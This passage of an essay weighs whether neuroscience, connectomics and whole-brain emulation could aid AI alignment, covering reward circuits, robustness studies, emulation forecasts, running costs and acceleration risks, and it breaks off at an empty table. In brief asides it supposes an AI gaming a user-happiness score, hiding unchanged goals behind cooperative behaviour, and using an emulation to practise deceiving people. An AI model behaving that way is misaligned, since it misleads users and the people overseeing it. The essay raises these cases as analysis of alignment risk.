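It is well established that brains contain reward mechanisms. Some dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. According to Mineault and colleagues, researchers have begun to trace separate components of the reward system in the fruit fly's wiring and in areas of the mouse brain that regulate the need for company. Recent cell atlases also show that most of the brain's genetically distinct cell types lie below the cortex, which fits Byrnes's picture of many specialised circuits there. But the argument depends on social instincts, affection and parental care, which are among the rewards that neuroscientists understand least.

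It is also unclear how much of human morality comes from innate rewards. Sarma and Hay, whose work the review discusses, divide human values into those people share with other mammals, those that human cognition adds, and those that societies and cultures have developed. A map of a mouse brain could help with the mammalian part at most. Byrnes can reply that people learn the rest through innate rewards, and songbirds show how something like this can happen. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and while it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected. The reward circuits are ancient, but the bird learned from its tutor what a good note sounds like. If human values work this way, engineers who copied the innate circuits would still need to give their AI a suitable upbringing.

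At the 2024 Foresight workshop, Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio, gave a talk on connectomics and AI safety. According to Rao's summary, he thought wiring maps could guide the design of brain-inspired AGI by revealing the circuits that encode social instincts and control learning. The maps could also reduce the number of unknown values in an emulation and support brain-computer interfaces that keep people involved in working out how to align AGI. Payne thought connectomics could produce results for alignment within about a decade, once microscopy could handle whole mouse brains. These were hopes for the technology, and Rao's summary includes no findings about social circuits.

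Marblestone and Payne, two of the NeuroAI review's co-authors, have since turned the idea about social instincts into a plan in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They want to map the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, chosen for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs, tree shrews are fiercely territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies somewhat like those of ants. Comparing the maps should show which circuits all the animals share and which vary, and Marblestone and Payne hope this will provide a "reference design" for artificial motivation. In the fourth year they would invite alignment researchers to a public event to search the maps for steering circuits.

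Five brains from four species is a small sample for this purpose. A vole differs from a mouse in many ways besides its mating habits, and the plan doesn't include a second vole species with different mating habits. If wiring varies as much between individual mammals as it does between individual worms, one brain per species also won't show which differences are between species and which are between individuals.

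A map would also show only where a difference lies, so experimenters would have to stimulate or silence the circuit in a living animal to find out what it does. Byrnes accepts that connectomes would need a lot of interpretation and probably follow-up experiments. He would like the maps to include neuropeptides and their receptors. He would also prefer maps of human brains, because he suspects that human social drives may differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's. If he is right, researchers could learn from small mammals how a brain turns company into a reward without learning how the human brain does it.

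### Copying the brain's robustness

Mineault and colleagues propose borrowing selected human traits, because they don't think humans are safe enough to copy wholesale. They mention war, prejudice and our failure to cooperate across social boundaries. One trait they would borrow is robustness, the ability to cope with unusual inputs. Image-recognition programs are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly to cause a wrong answer. People are much harder to fool this way.

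Several groups have tried to transfer some of this robustness from animals. They train a network to recognise images while making its internal activity more like that of neurons in an animal looking at pictures. In one experiment, recordings from about 8,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex improved a network's accuracy on noisy images by 22.5%. In another, recordings from 188 monkey neurons improved accuracy by roughly 10–21% on images deliberately altered to fool the network.

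These are real results in designed AI, but most of the experiments compared their networks with undefended ones. The standard defence, adversarial training, includes altered pictures in the training data. To compare the two methods, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. On the smallest dataset, a network with ordinary training got 45% of the attacked examples right. Imitating the robust network's internal activity raised this to 62%, while adversarial training raised it to 68%. Using both methods beat adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point, a gain that developers could probably match by doubling the computing.

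In a further simulation, the benefit of imitation shrank and eventually disappeared as the experimenters made the imitated activity noisier, which is a bad sign because real neurons are noisy. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct route from neural data to robust AI is rather narrow, although understanding how brains achieve robustness might still inspire better algorithms. As far as they knew in late 2024, nobody had tried the most straightforward test, which is to train a network purely to imitate neural data on a large scale and then attack it.

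Robustness is only part of alignment. A driving system that recognises every pedestrian correctly is safer to have on the road, but accurate recognition does not ensure that its goals include protecting pedestrians.

### Training AI on brain recordings

Two people may both return a lost wallet, one out of honesty and the other because she has noticed a camera. Their brain activity presumably differs, so some researchers want to train AI on recordings of people's brain activity, so that it learns how people reach a decision as well as what they decide.

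The best early results come from speech. Moussa and colleagues adjusted three families of speech models using functional MRI scans of people listening to stories. These scans track blood flow in the brain. The models became better at tasks that depend on meaning and relied less on the raw sound. In the experiment closest to alignment, another group trained language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no effect. Mineault and colleagues plausibly suggest that the dataset may have been too small, but they had not yet seen a clear demonstration that training on brain data helps with anything directly relevant to AI safety.

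It is also unclear why anyone should scan people instead of asking them. According to estimates in the review, speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, and a wide range of other behaviour conveys up to about 10. In a survey of brain-reading devices, implanted electrodes reached about 13 bits per second when decoding speech, and the best result from functional MRI was about 7. Scanners also need dedicated rooms and technicians, whereas anybody can answer a questionnaire at home.

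Mineault and colleagues accept that brain data are worth collecting only if they reveal something behaviour cannot, or if they become cheaper per bit. Cheap behavioural data can be surprisingly useful. Lindsey and colleagues asked people to click on the important parts of pictures and trained vision models to attend to the same places. The models became harder to fool and more like the monkey visual system, although the training used no brain recordings.

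### Inferring what the brain rewards

Working out the brain's reward function would come closest to what Byrnes wants. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers rewards from behaviour, but many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. A man who never goes to the gym may dislike exercise, or he may want to go and keep putting it off. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about how rational he is.

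Brain recordings could narrow the possibilities. In the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal a prediction error δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the total reward the animal expected before the event, V(s′) is what it expects afterwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. Rearranging gives

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Suppose a thirsty rat expects rewards worth 2 units, drinks, and then expects nothing more. If its dopamine neurons signal an error of +3, the drink was worth 5. An experimenter who could measure the error, δ, and estimate the expected future reward, V, could recover the reward function piece by piece. This is harder in practice because different dopamine neurons carry different signals, which also depend on the animal's internal state. The reward function also changes with age, company and appetite. For example,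 the same drink is worth much less to a rat that has just had one.

Mineault and colleagues think that this last feature could make AI safer. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. An AI whose reward for each paperclip shrank as it made more would have less reason to continue. The idea is sensible, but engineers can already program such a reward without a connectome. Brain research would be more useful for rewards that nobody knows how to write down, such as the pleasure of another person's company.

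Another approach is to train artificial networks on various goals and see which one ends up most like the brain, but so far this hasn't identified the brain's goals very well. By late 2024, scores on a leading set of benchmarks for similarity to the brain's visual system had been flat for about six years. In one language study, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so a network can evidently resemble a brain without having the same goal.

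### Borrowing neuroscientists' methods

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, and some of its methods come from neuroscience or closely resemble methods used there. In one study, researchers looked for units in an image network that responded to curves. They found which pictures excited each unit most, then tested the units with curves at different angles, much as neuroscientists have tested cells in the visual cortex for decades. Finally, they hand-built a circuit that reproduced the main findings.

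Interpretability researchers also use sparse autoencoders, programs that break a language model's tangled activity into features that people can label. The technique resembles sparse coding, a method neuroscientists developed to explain vision. Researchers can also steer a model by adjusting these features. When they strengthened one in the language model Claude, the model kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge. Similar interventions might suppress flattery or dangerous advice.

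This part of the programme has the best experimental support, but that evidence does little to justify brain mapping. Researchers borrowed methods for studying networks rather than facts about human kindness, and Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas. An AI researcher can read every connection strength in a model and replay any moment of its activity, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The review suggests that neuroscience may now have more to learn from AI interpretability, although it recommends trying more connectomics methods on AI models.

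### What would transfer to current AI

Current language models learn mostly by predicting text, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings and other rewards. The hardest premise to defend is that lessons from the brain would apply to these models, since they have nothing like a hypothalamus.

| What engineers would borrow | Could current AI use it? | Evidence by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
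| Methods for analysing networks | Yes, and it already does | Tested on image and language models |
| Robust vision | Yes | Better than no defence; in simulations, worse than adversarial training and only slightly helpful when added to it |
| Brain recordings as training data | Yes | Some gains for speech models, none in the moral-decision experiment |
| General features of biological rewards | Probably | Measured in animals, proposed for AI |
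| Innate social circuits | Mostly brain-like AI | Proposal only |

The argument for transferring rewards from brains to AI is that a reward function is mathematics, which either cells or chips can calculate. But an innate circuit that responds to a friend's face or touch would have no input in a program that receives only text. Engineers could instead use a second program to estimate how happy the user is, but the model might then learn to produce whatever text gets a high score, even if the user isn't happy. The same rewards could also have different effects on a learner that is built differently and has different experiences as it develops.

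Marblestone and Payne argue that existing methods have a worse problem. Training on human ratings shapes a model's outward behaviour but seems to leave its hidden goals unchanged, and they compare the result to a sociopath who acts cooperatively without caring about anyone. They say mammals have several overlapping reward signals that keep one another in check. The comparison shows why good behaviour isn't enough, but it also suggests how specific the reference design would have to be. A sociopath has a mammalian brain too, so engineers would need to know how his differs from a kind person's, which they couldn't learn by studying voles.

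Byrnes mostly avoids the transfer problem because his argument is about AGI that works like the brain. In 2023 he expected language models and their successors to level off before they could radically transform the world, and the 2025 podcast discusses why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. If he is right, the steering circuits could be among the most important things to map. But language models have become far more capable since 2023, so this bet looks riskier now. If AGI comes from systems trained roughly as they are today, knowing how the hypothalamus works will probably help much less.

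Researchers can test the transfer premise on a small scale without waiting for a connectome. At the 2024 workshop, Diogo de Lucena of the company AE Studio described how he and his colleagues had trained networks to model themselves, an approach inspired by a theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. The networks became less complex, which might make them easier for other agents to predict and cooperate with.

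A working group at the workshop wanted to combine this method with AI agents that have something like bodily needs, and to build a benchmark for prosocial behaviour that would also cover language models. According to Rao, the group estimated that the work would take three years and need about $1 million to start. Experiments have shown the reduction in complexity but not the hoped-for kindness. The participants warned that an AI that understands feelings without sharing them could be dangerous.

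### An emulation as a reference specimen

Some of these problems would go away if engineers didn't try to build the brain's mechanisms into AI. One reader of Byrnes's post suggests that an AI could instead study an emulation to infer human values, and that this might work even if the emulation ran too slowly to be useful for anything else.

An emulation would have some advantages over a living person. Someone who has just answered a question remembers the answer, which affects what she says next. An emulation could start from the same saved state every time, so an AI could ask it about a medical dilemma in fifty different wordings and find out which of its answers depend on the wording. With permission and a lot more computing time, the AI could also let the emulation think about a hard question for a simulated year and see whether it changed its mind.

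The obvious objection is that people are already available to ask. Language models have also learned a great deal about human values from vast amounts of writing, including how people disagree, whereas a single emulation would represent one person's views. Lack of information may not be the main problem, since an AI that understands what people want but doesn't care could use the emulation to practise deceiving them.

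The specimen would be most useful where people's answers are unreliable, for example when they don't know their own motives or would think differently after long reflection. But a frozen emulation cannot reflect for a year, so this use requires the full update rules. A wiring map on its own cannot answer questions. An AI might one day infer someone's values directly from a scan, but if it reported that a woman cared less about her children than she claimed, people could check this only by looking at how she treats them and what she says.

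## Whether emulation could arrive in time and at a usable cost

An emulated person can lower the risk from AGI only if the emulation exists before AGI does, or soon enough afterwards to influence what people do with AGI. The emulation also has to be cheap enough to run for longer than a demonstration. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that researchers tend to believe the first AGI will not be an emulation. Forecasts differ widely on how much later emulation would arrive.

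### Forecasts for emulation and for AGI

Schons thinks researchers could build a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) contains a similar forecast and puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If that succeeds, Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which might delay it until the end of the century.

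Even the mouse date may be early, since MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse brain. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) provides an older forecast for human emulation. The model repeatedly draws random values for the unknowns to produce a spread of possible dates. The median is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

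AGI forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters define AGI differently. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and the "first general AI system". For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's dates in the table assume this happens.

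| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One AI system that passes a text-based Turing test, a language puzzle test and a school maths exam, and learns an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One AI system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers expert exam questions, writes programs and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
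| Superforecasters, June 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| AI experts, June 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| Schons, 2026 | A human emulation that copies nobody in particular | Late 2040s |
| Sandberg, 2014 | The technology for human emulation | 2064 |

By the Metaculus dates, emulation would arrive at least 15 years too late. By the Forecasting Research Institute's dates, it might arrive at about the same time as AGI. However, the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Its definition of AGI is also demanding, and an AI system could become dangerous well before it outperformed nearly every professional in every office job.

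The AI Futures Project, whose members tend to expect AGI early, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. If that pace continued for three years, AI systems could complete tasks roughly 250 to 500 times as long as they can now. No part of brain emulation has a comparable record of improvement, except perhaps the software that traces neurons.

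The comparison is also too favorable to emulation, because Schons expects the first human models to combine data from many people, while the safety proposals that rely on a trusted person's character need a copy of that person. He considers such a copy even more speculative.

### How long emulation would take with AGI's help

AGI might shorten the wait for emulation. Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work involves handling tissue, which people learn to do over years in a laboratory.

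The most detailed estimate of the delay is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which the user djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong. The author says the ideas are their own but that they used the AI model Claude extensively for the writing and rough calculations. The appendices, which the author describes as less polished and mostly written by Claude, contain mistakes. One appendix allows six and a half hours to image a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, but the main text gives that time for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. The same appendix has a one-millimetre block swelling to 16 centimetres across instead of 16 millimetres, which inflates the gel's volume a thousandfold. Neither mistake affects the memo's main conclusion about timing.

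The author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, so human emulation would come afterwards. A very capable AI could then proofread wiring maps almost for free and choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for chemicals to soak into tissue and for neurons to grow. The author describes three steps, each of which largely has to wait for the one before:

1. Working out how neurons respond and change takes 3 to 12 months. Technicians grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then preserve them and measure their molecules. Each batch needs one to three months to mature, and there have to be at least two batches, one to derive the rules and one to check them.
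2. Testing the method on mice takes 2 to 4 months. At least one mouse brain has to go through the whole process so that researchers can compare the emulation's behaviour with a real mouse's.
3. Scanning the human brain takes 2 to 4 months, even with thousands of microscopes working in parallel.

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The author gives about six months as the very optimistic total, which presumably lets some steps overlap, and thinks more than a year is more realistic. The six months also assume that everything works the first time and that somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. (The memo's opening summary is gloomier, with emulation arriving several years after AGI.)

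Skipping the mouse would be risky. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later found that they should have labelled one more protein, they could not add the label to that brain. A cautious team might want to test monkeys as well. The author's list also stops at the human scan, although the emulated person would need testing before anyone relied on their judgement. At five times human speed, which the author considers about the maximum, testing whether an emulation stayed sane for a simulated year would take more than ten weeks.

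The first step is the least certain because nobody knows how many measurements it needs. The author estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. A computer could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse, which would avoid most of the waiting. Each simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but AI might find far more efficient ways to run the simulations, and the six-month figure depends on it doing so.

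AI might also invent a better scanner. The author doubts it, since any scanner has to extract petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, and the methods that work in living brains are far too coarse or too shallow. But the author admits to not having thought very hard about alternatives, and a superintelligent AI presumably would. The estimate also assumes an AI that is superb at every kind of digital work. An AI that barely met the Metaculus definition of a general system might not be able to do all this, in which case the wait would be longer.

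### What a copy would cost to run

The memo's central estimate is that an emulated person would need 20,000 H100 graphics processors (GPUs), which AI companies use. At $2 per GPU-hour, running them would cost $40,000 an hour. In that hour, the emulation would do one hour of work at human speed or five hours of work at five times human speed, so each hour of work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A skilled professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much.

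The reduced estimate of 20,000 GPUs depends on a program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simple program would update every synapse 10,000 times per simulated second, but neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of those updates would change nothing. Skipping them makes the whole emulation run 10 to 50 times as fast on the same chips. The number of GPUs then depends on memory, because the state of every synapse has to stay available even when idle.

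The memo's main text puts that state at 3–5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU, the emulation would need 37,500 to 62,500 GPUs, but the author's range is 10,000 to 40,000. The author's range is lower because, as an appendix explains, it assumes that the program stores many of the numbers at half the usual precision and, in the central and optimistic cases, also deletes the weakest synapses. The table shows the costs without the author's rounding.

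| What the emulation keeps in memory | Petabytes | GPUs | Cost per hour of running | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, at full precision | 5 | 62,500 | $125,000 | $25,000–125,000 |
| Every synapse, mostly at half precision | 3.5 | 43,750 | $87,500 | $17,500–87,500 |
| Half precision, many weak synapses deleted | 2 | 25,000 | $50,000 | $10,000–50,000 |
| Half precision, most weak synapses deleted | 1 | 12,500 | $25,000 | $5,000–25,000 |

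One suggested way to cut the cost is to delete between half and nine-tenths of the synapses, but nobody has checked whether a biologically detailed brain model still works after that. Deletion also seems ill-suited to an emulation meant to preserve one person's character, since weak connections may hold some of the memories and habits that distinguish that person. Without deletion, the cost is more like $90,000 to $125,000 an hour.

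Schons also gives a figure of 20,000 GPUs for a human brain, but it doesn't independently support the memo's estimate because it is for the simplest possible model of each neuron. The memo's figure is for more detailed neurons running on much more efficient software. Schons also expects the GPUs to spend most of their time moving data. In the Fudan University simulation, 14,000 GPUs ran a heavily simplified brain at 1/120th of natural speed. At $2 per GPU-hour, simulating one hour of brain activity this way would cost about $3.4 million. The memo's estimate therefore depends on a huge improvement over anything engineers have run, and its author concedes that nobody has measured how fast spikes would travel between so many chips.

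Communication also limits speed. The program has to recalculate every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish before the next step begins. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds, and calculating the neurons takes about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone. Extra chips would help but raise the cost. The first copies would be slower and more expensive than the workers Hanson forecast.

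Running one emulation continuously for a year would cost about $350 million at the memo's central price, enough to pay about 875 professionals for 2,000 hours each. That price rules out a workforce of copied researchers. A government might still pay for a few copies if it needed those particular people, or for a single emulation that alignment researchers could study.

The memo also uses today's prices, but an emulation would run on future computers. At the 2023 Foresight workshop, Michael Andregg, then at the computing company Fathom Radiant, expected the computing requirements to fall over the next five to ten years. An emulation's cost would have to fall 40- to 200-fold to match a professional's pay. That could well happen by the late 2040s, but cheaper chips would make AI cheaper too. The same 20,000 GPUs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, by the memo's estimate. According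 to Foresight Institute, Jacob Cannell told the workshop that emulation had to cost no more than AGI to be economically viable.

A cheaper option is distillation, which means training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation, though the expensive emulation would still have to be built first. By one estimate cited in the memo, matching the brain's cognitive work takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second, several hundred times less than the biological model needs. If that were enough, and if memory stopped being the limit, about 15 GPUs could run a copy for roughly $30 an hour, less than a professional's pay. The author thinks distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable price, but is much less confident that it could capture how someone's beliefs change over months or years. Producing the training data for that might require running the full emulation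 for years of simulated time.

### Low-fidelity emulation

Low-fidelity emulation aims directly for the cheap version by training a network on recordings instead of scanning the brain's wiring. Supporters hope this will be faster and cheaper than copying the biology. Catalin Mitelut of New York University has a grant from Foresight Institute to try it on rodents. According to Rao, he plans to record their neurons at length while they move freely, then use the methods behind language models to predict each animal's behaviour and brain activity. His project's title calls for a Turing test for cloned animals, which would presumably check whether an observer can tell the model's behaviour from the animal's.

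If this works, researchers could skip many steps in the memo's schedule. They would not need to know the rules by which each synapse changes, as long as the network learned their effects. At the 2024 workshop, Patrick Mineault estimated that there might already be nearly enough data to train large general models of brain activity. He equated about a million hours of neural recordings with a trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models train on.

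But a million hours is 114 years, longer than almost anyone lives. The data would have to come from many brains, so it would produce a generic model, which researchers would then adjust to one person using far fewer recordings. At the 2023 workshop, Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey similarly proposed growing a standard "blueprint" brain in simulation, then fitting it to an individual with data such as EEG (electrical signals measured through the scalp). It is unclear whether the adjustment would capture more than the person's habits, because recordings made during brain surgery cover very few neurons and scalp recordings average over vast numbers of cells.

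The networks trained on worm recordings aren't encouraging either, since they could predict neural activity only about 20 seconds ahead. A human model might predict ordinary behaviour for longer, because people are consistent in ways that don't require knowing what each neuron is doing. Language models already rely on this consistency. But the more a low-fidelity model relies on behavioural data rather than brain data, the more it resembles a chatbot trained on someone's diary, and the less reason there is to expect it to share that person's values in unfamiliar situations.

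Low-fidelity emulation is therefore the version most likely to arrive before AGI, but it also gives the least assurance about whose values it has. It could still help neuroscience. Mineault pointed out that researchers can inspect every part of a virtual brain, repeat an experiment exactly, and remove a component to see what changes, which might speed up work on a more faithful emulation.

### Five-year and ten-year plans

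At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. According to Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, he proposed using transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to learn the "structural language of the brain" from images. He thought scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Researchers would practise on simpler brains first, and transformers with unlimited memory for earlier inputs would substitute for the brain's ability to learn.

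McIntyre's five-year timeline ends in May 2028. By autumn 2025 nobody had mapped even a whole mouse brain, and the memo estimates that a one-year human scan would cost about $4 billion, forty times McIntyre's estimate. His confidence in AI has held up better, since Schons reports that PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. But tracing neurons does not reveal how they behave. At the 2024 workshop, Aurelia Song of Nectome proposed combining wiring maps with a model trained on MRI scans. Rao's summary of the talk gives no date for an upload.

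Researchers have missed such a date before. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. In 2024 the Fudan team was still guessing the brain's wiring.

David Dalrymple's ten-year plan, also from 2023, deals more directly with how to turn a scan into a working model. He would use expansion microscopy with fluorescent labels to find the receptors at each synapse, and many automated machines to slice and image the tissue in parallel. Laboratories would stimulate slices of living human brain tissue and organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells) to learn how neurons with particular receptors behave. AI would then use the results to fill in the values that the scan doesn't show. He expected tracing axons to be difficult.

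*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue with Sandberg and the alignment researcher Lisa Thiergart about whether the plan would work (davidad is Dalrymple's online name). One possible obstacle they discuss is that barcoding would be hard to do in a human brain, though better tracing software could make it unnecessary.

Dalrymple's plan resembles the memo's first and third steps, stretched over ten years and done without AGI. That makes it more plausible than McIntyre's, though it still needs far more money and people than the field has. Ten years from the workshop is May 2033, about seven months after the Metaculus date for a general AI system, so even a project that had started right after the workshop and stayed on schedule would probably have finished a little late.

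### What a slowdown would have to achieve

The memo identifies only one scenario in which emulation could matter much. In that scenario, governments recognise that further AI development is dangerous, agree on a global moratorium and keep to it long enough for someone to build and use emulations. Assuming emulations would be useful at all, the memo's guess is a 10% chance that politics permits such a moratorium.

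Recent calls for some kind of slowdown include *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September 2026. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace AI development. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

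How long the pause must last depends on when it begins. If governments stop AI development after AI can do most of the intellectual work of neuroscience, the author's estimate of roughly a year could apply. If they stop it earlier, emulation researchers lose the help that makes a year possible, and emulation might not arrive until around Schons's date of the late 2040s. Existing AI could still help with tasks such as tracing neurons, but the pause might have to last two decades.

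A simple model from the memo shows how much harder the longer pause would be to sustain. If a moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the probability that it lasts T months is approximately

P = e^(−hT)

If a moratorium lasts five years on average and collapses at a constant rate (h) of 1/60 per month, it has an 82% chance of lasting the 12 months that emulation might take with AGI's help, but only about a 2% chance of lasting 20 years. Real agreements don't collapse at a constant rate, and one that lasted its first few years might become more stable as countries learned to monitor each other.

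Emulations would also make a pause in AI development harder to monitor. A cluster of 20,000 or more AI chips could run an emulation or train an AI model, so inspectors would have to check what it was being used for. Countries would have to agree to the pause while somebody developed a slower and more expensive alternative. They might accept this if they distrusted AI enough. But a pause would also give alignment researchers more time to work on designed AI, and emulation would have to compete with that work for people and money.

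## Whether emulation research could increase the danger

If emulation arrives too late to affect AGI, the money spent on it for AI safety is wasted. Critics fear that the research could also increase the danger. It might help AI developers build AGI sooner, long before anybody has emulated a person. And if somebody does emulate a person, emulated people might themselves be dangerous. Foresight Institute notes that past discussions of whether the research would speed up AGI produced no consensus.

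### How partial emulations could help AI developers

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* sets out the first worry at length. Its author accepts that a faithful emulation of a person would be very valuable, because that person could make themselves more intelligent and then stop a dangerous AGI. The objection is to what researchers would produce along the way. The argument has five premises:

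1. Researchers will learn to emulate parts of the brain long before they can emulate a whole one.
2. Some of those parts will contain what makes human brains so capable.
3. AI developers will get hold of them and use them.
4. The parts won't bring human values with them.
5. Most projects that make real progress will still stop well short of a whole emulation.

The author concludes that solving nearly the whole problem would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. Even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as a partial solution, as would the tools for making one.

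Researchers will almost certainly master some parts of the brain before others, because some are easier to reach with instruments or better understood. Progress so far fits this pattern. For example, the fruit fly model reproduces feeding but can't learn.

The claim about values concerns what happens when researchers lack data on some mechanism and train an artificial network to fill the gap. It is much easier to find a component that works than the one the human brain uses. The author imagines an emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges because its learning rules aren't human. AI developers who saw this would also discover that they could make a copied piece of brain more capable by training artificial networks to supply the rest.

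One commenter on the essay objects that AI companies are already making rapid progress without this research. The author replies that anyone who wants an emulation to rescue humanity must think it could do something that AI systems can't yet do. If so, that ability would exist in a computer before the emulation was finished, and somebody could take it. This is a good reply to people who hope an emulation will make itself superintelligent. It works less well against those who want a copied person to supervise AI, because they value the copy mainly for its trustworthiness, which wouldn't help a developer who wants a more powerful system.

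The author considers three ways to avoid the problem. A single project could keep its results secret, but it would need many people for many years, and some would leave and take their knowledge with them. Even the news that a method works would help others. A project could also try to copy brains without understanding them, but the author expects it would still have to test its methods on small pieces, and anyone able to copy a whole brain could copy a chunk of cortex. Researchers could also leave out the update rules and build a frozen emulation. That might be safe, but the author thinks a person who lasts one minute would be about as useful as a current language model.

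It is harder to object to wiring maps. A commenter who defends connectomics repeats Byrnes's argument that wiring maps reveal little about how a brain learns, and points out that neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A complete map might therefore add little that is both new and dangerous. The essay's author replies that the essay's argument isn't mainly about projects that only make maps, and admits not knowing whether such maps would help AI developers.

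The two also disagree about strategy. The author wants to delay AGI for as long as possible, and distrusts anyone who offers to speed it up slightly in return for progress on alignment, because earlier bargains like that went badly. The commenter agrees that those bargains went badly, but doubts that anyone can delay AGI indefinitely and so thinks a small acceleration can be worth accepting.

The author is not a neuroscientist, formed these opinions recently, and hasn't looked hard for an emulation plan that would escape the criticism. The argument is most convincing for projects that try to discover the rules by which neurons learn, and unfortunately a useful emulation needs those rules.

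### What neuroscience has given AI so far

One test of the argument is how much AI has already borrowed from neuroscience. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sorts 20 major AI innovations by how strongly they are linked to neuroscience. Only two have a strong link: the idea of the neural network (1958) and convolutional networks, which process images (1989). Five more have a weak link, meaning that engineers or mathematicians would plausibly have come up with them anyway. The other 13 have no link, including the transformer and backpropagation, the standard way to train a network.

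Even some of the weak links between neuroscience and AI advances are doubtful. Temporal-difference learning, the method behind the dopamine equation, came from behavioural psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found the matching signals in dopamine neurons almost a decade later.

However, counting innovations gives the neural network the same weight as a slightly better training method, even though most of the other items on the list are improvements to neural networks. One borrowed idea started the field, so another could matter a great deal.

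The essay's author agrees that little has passed from neuroscience to AI, but blames the slow progress of neuroscience. On this view, the record is no guide to what would happen if a project came close to success. Such a project might reveal how neurons learn. At the 2023 workshop, Mitya Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation proposed that neurons are feedback controllers that learn from local information, without the error signals that backpropagation needs. If he is right, emulation researchers would learn something about the update rules, and AI researchers would have a new way to train networks. Another group at the workshop wanted to find the simplest organism to upload. According to Foresight Institute's summary, the results would guide further work on emulation and "the advancement of artificial superintelligence".

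Some companies would be interested. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish is developing brain-inspired AI models that should need much less power than language models. Investors valued the company at $2.5 billion. The essay quotes a Flourish neuroscientist who wants to collect data that would help discover the brain's "core algorithm", and mentions another group, Astera Neuro, with a similar plan.

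Flourish's funding supports the claim that AI developers would use what emulation researchers find. But it also means that a well-funded company is already looking for the brain's algorithms, whether or not an emulation project goes ahead. The essay's author concedes that if such a company finds them first, emulation researchers could no longer add much dangerous information.

### The estimate of one day

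The memo's appendix also estimates how much emulation research would speed up AI. It concludes that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation is

acceleration = F₁ × F₂ × 1 year

where F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and F₂ is $100 million divided by the amount the world spends each year on neuroscience relevant to computation. The date of AGI doesn't affect the answer. If AGI is ten years away instead of one, the $100 million is only a tenth as large a share of the total spending, but there are ten times as many years of progress to speed up.

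| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
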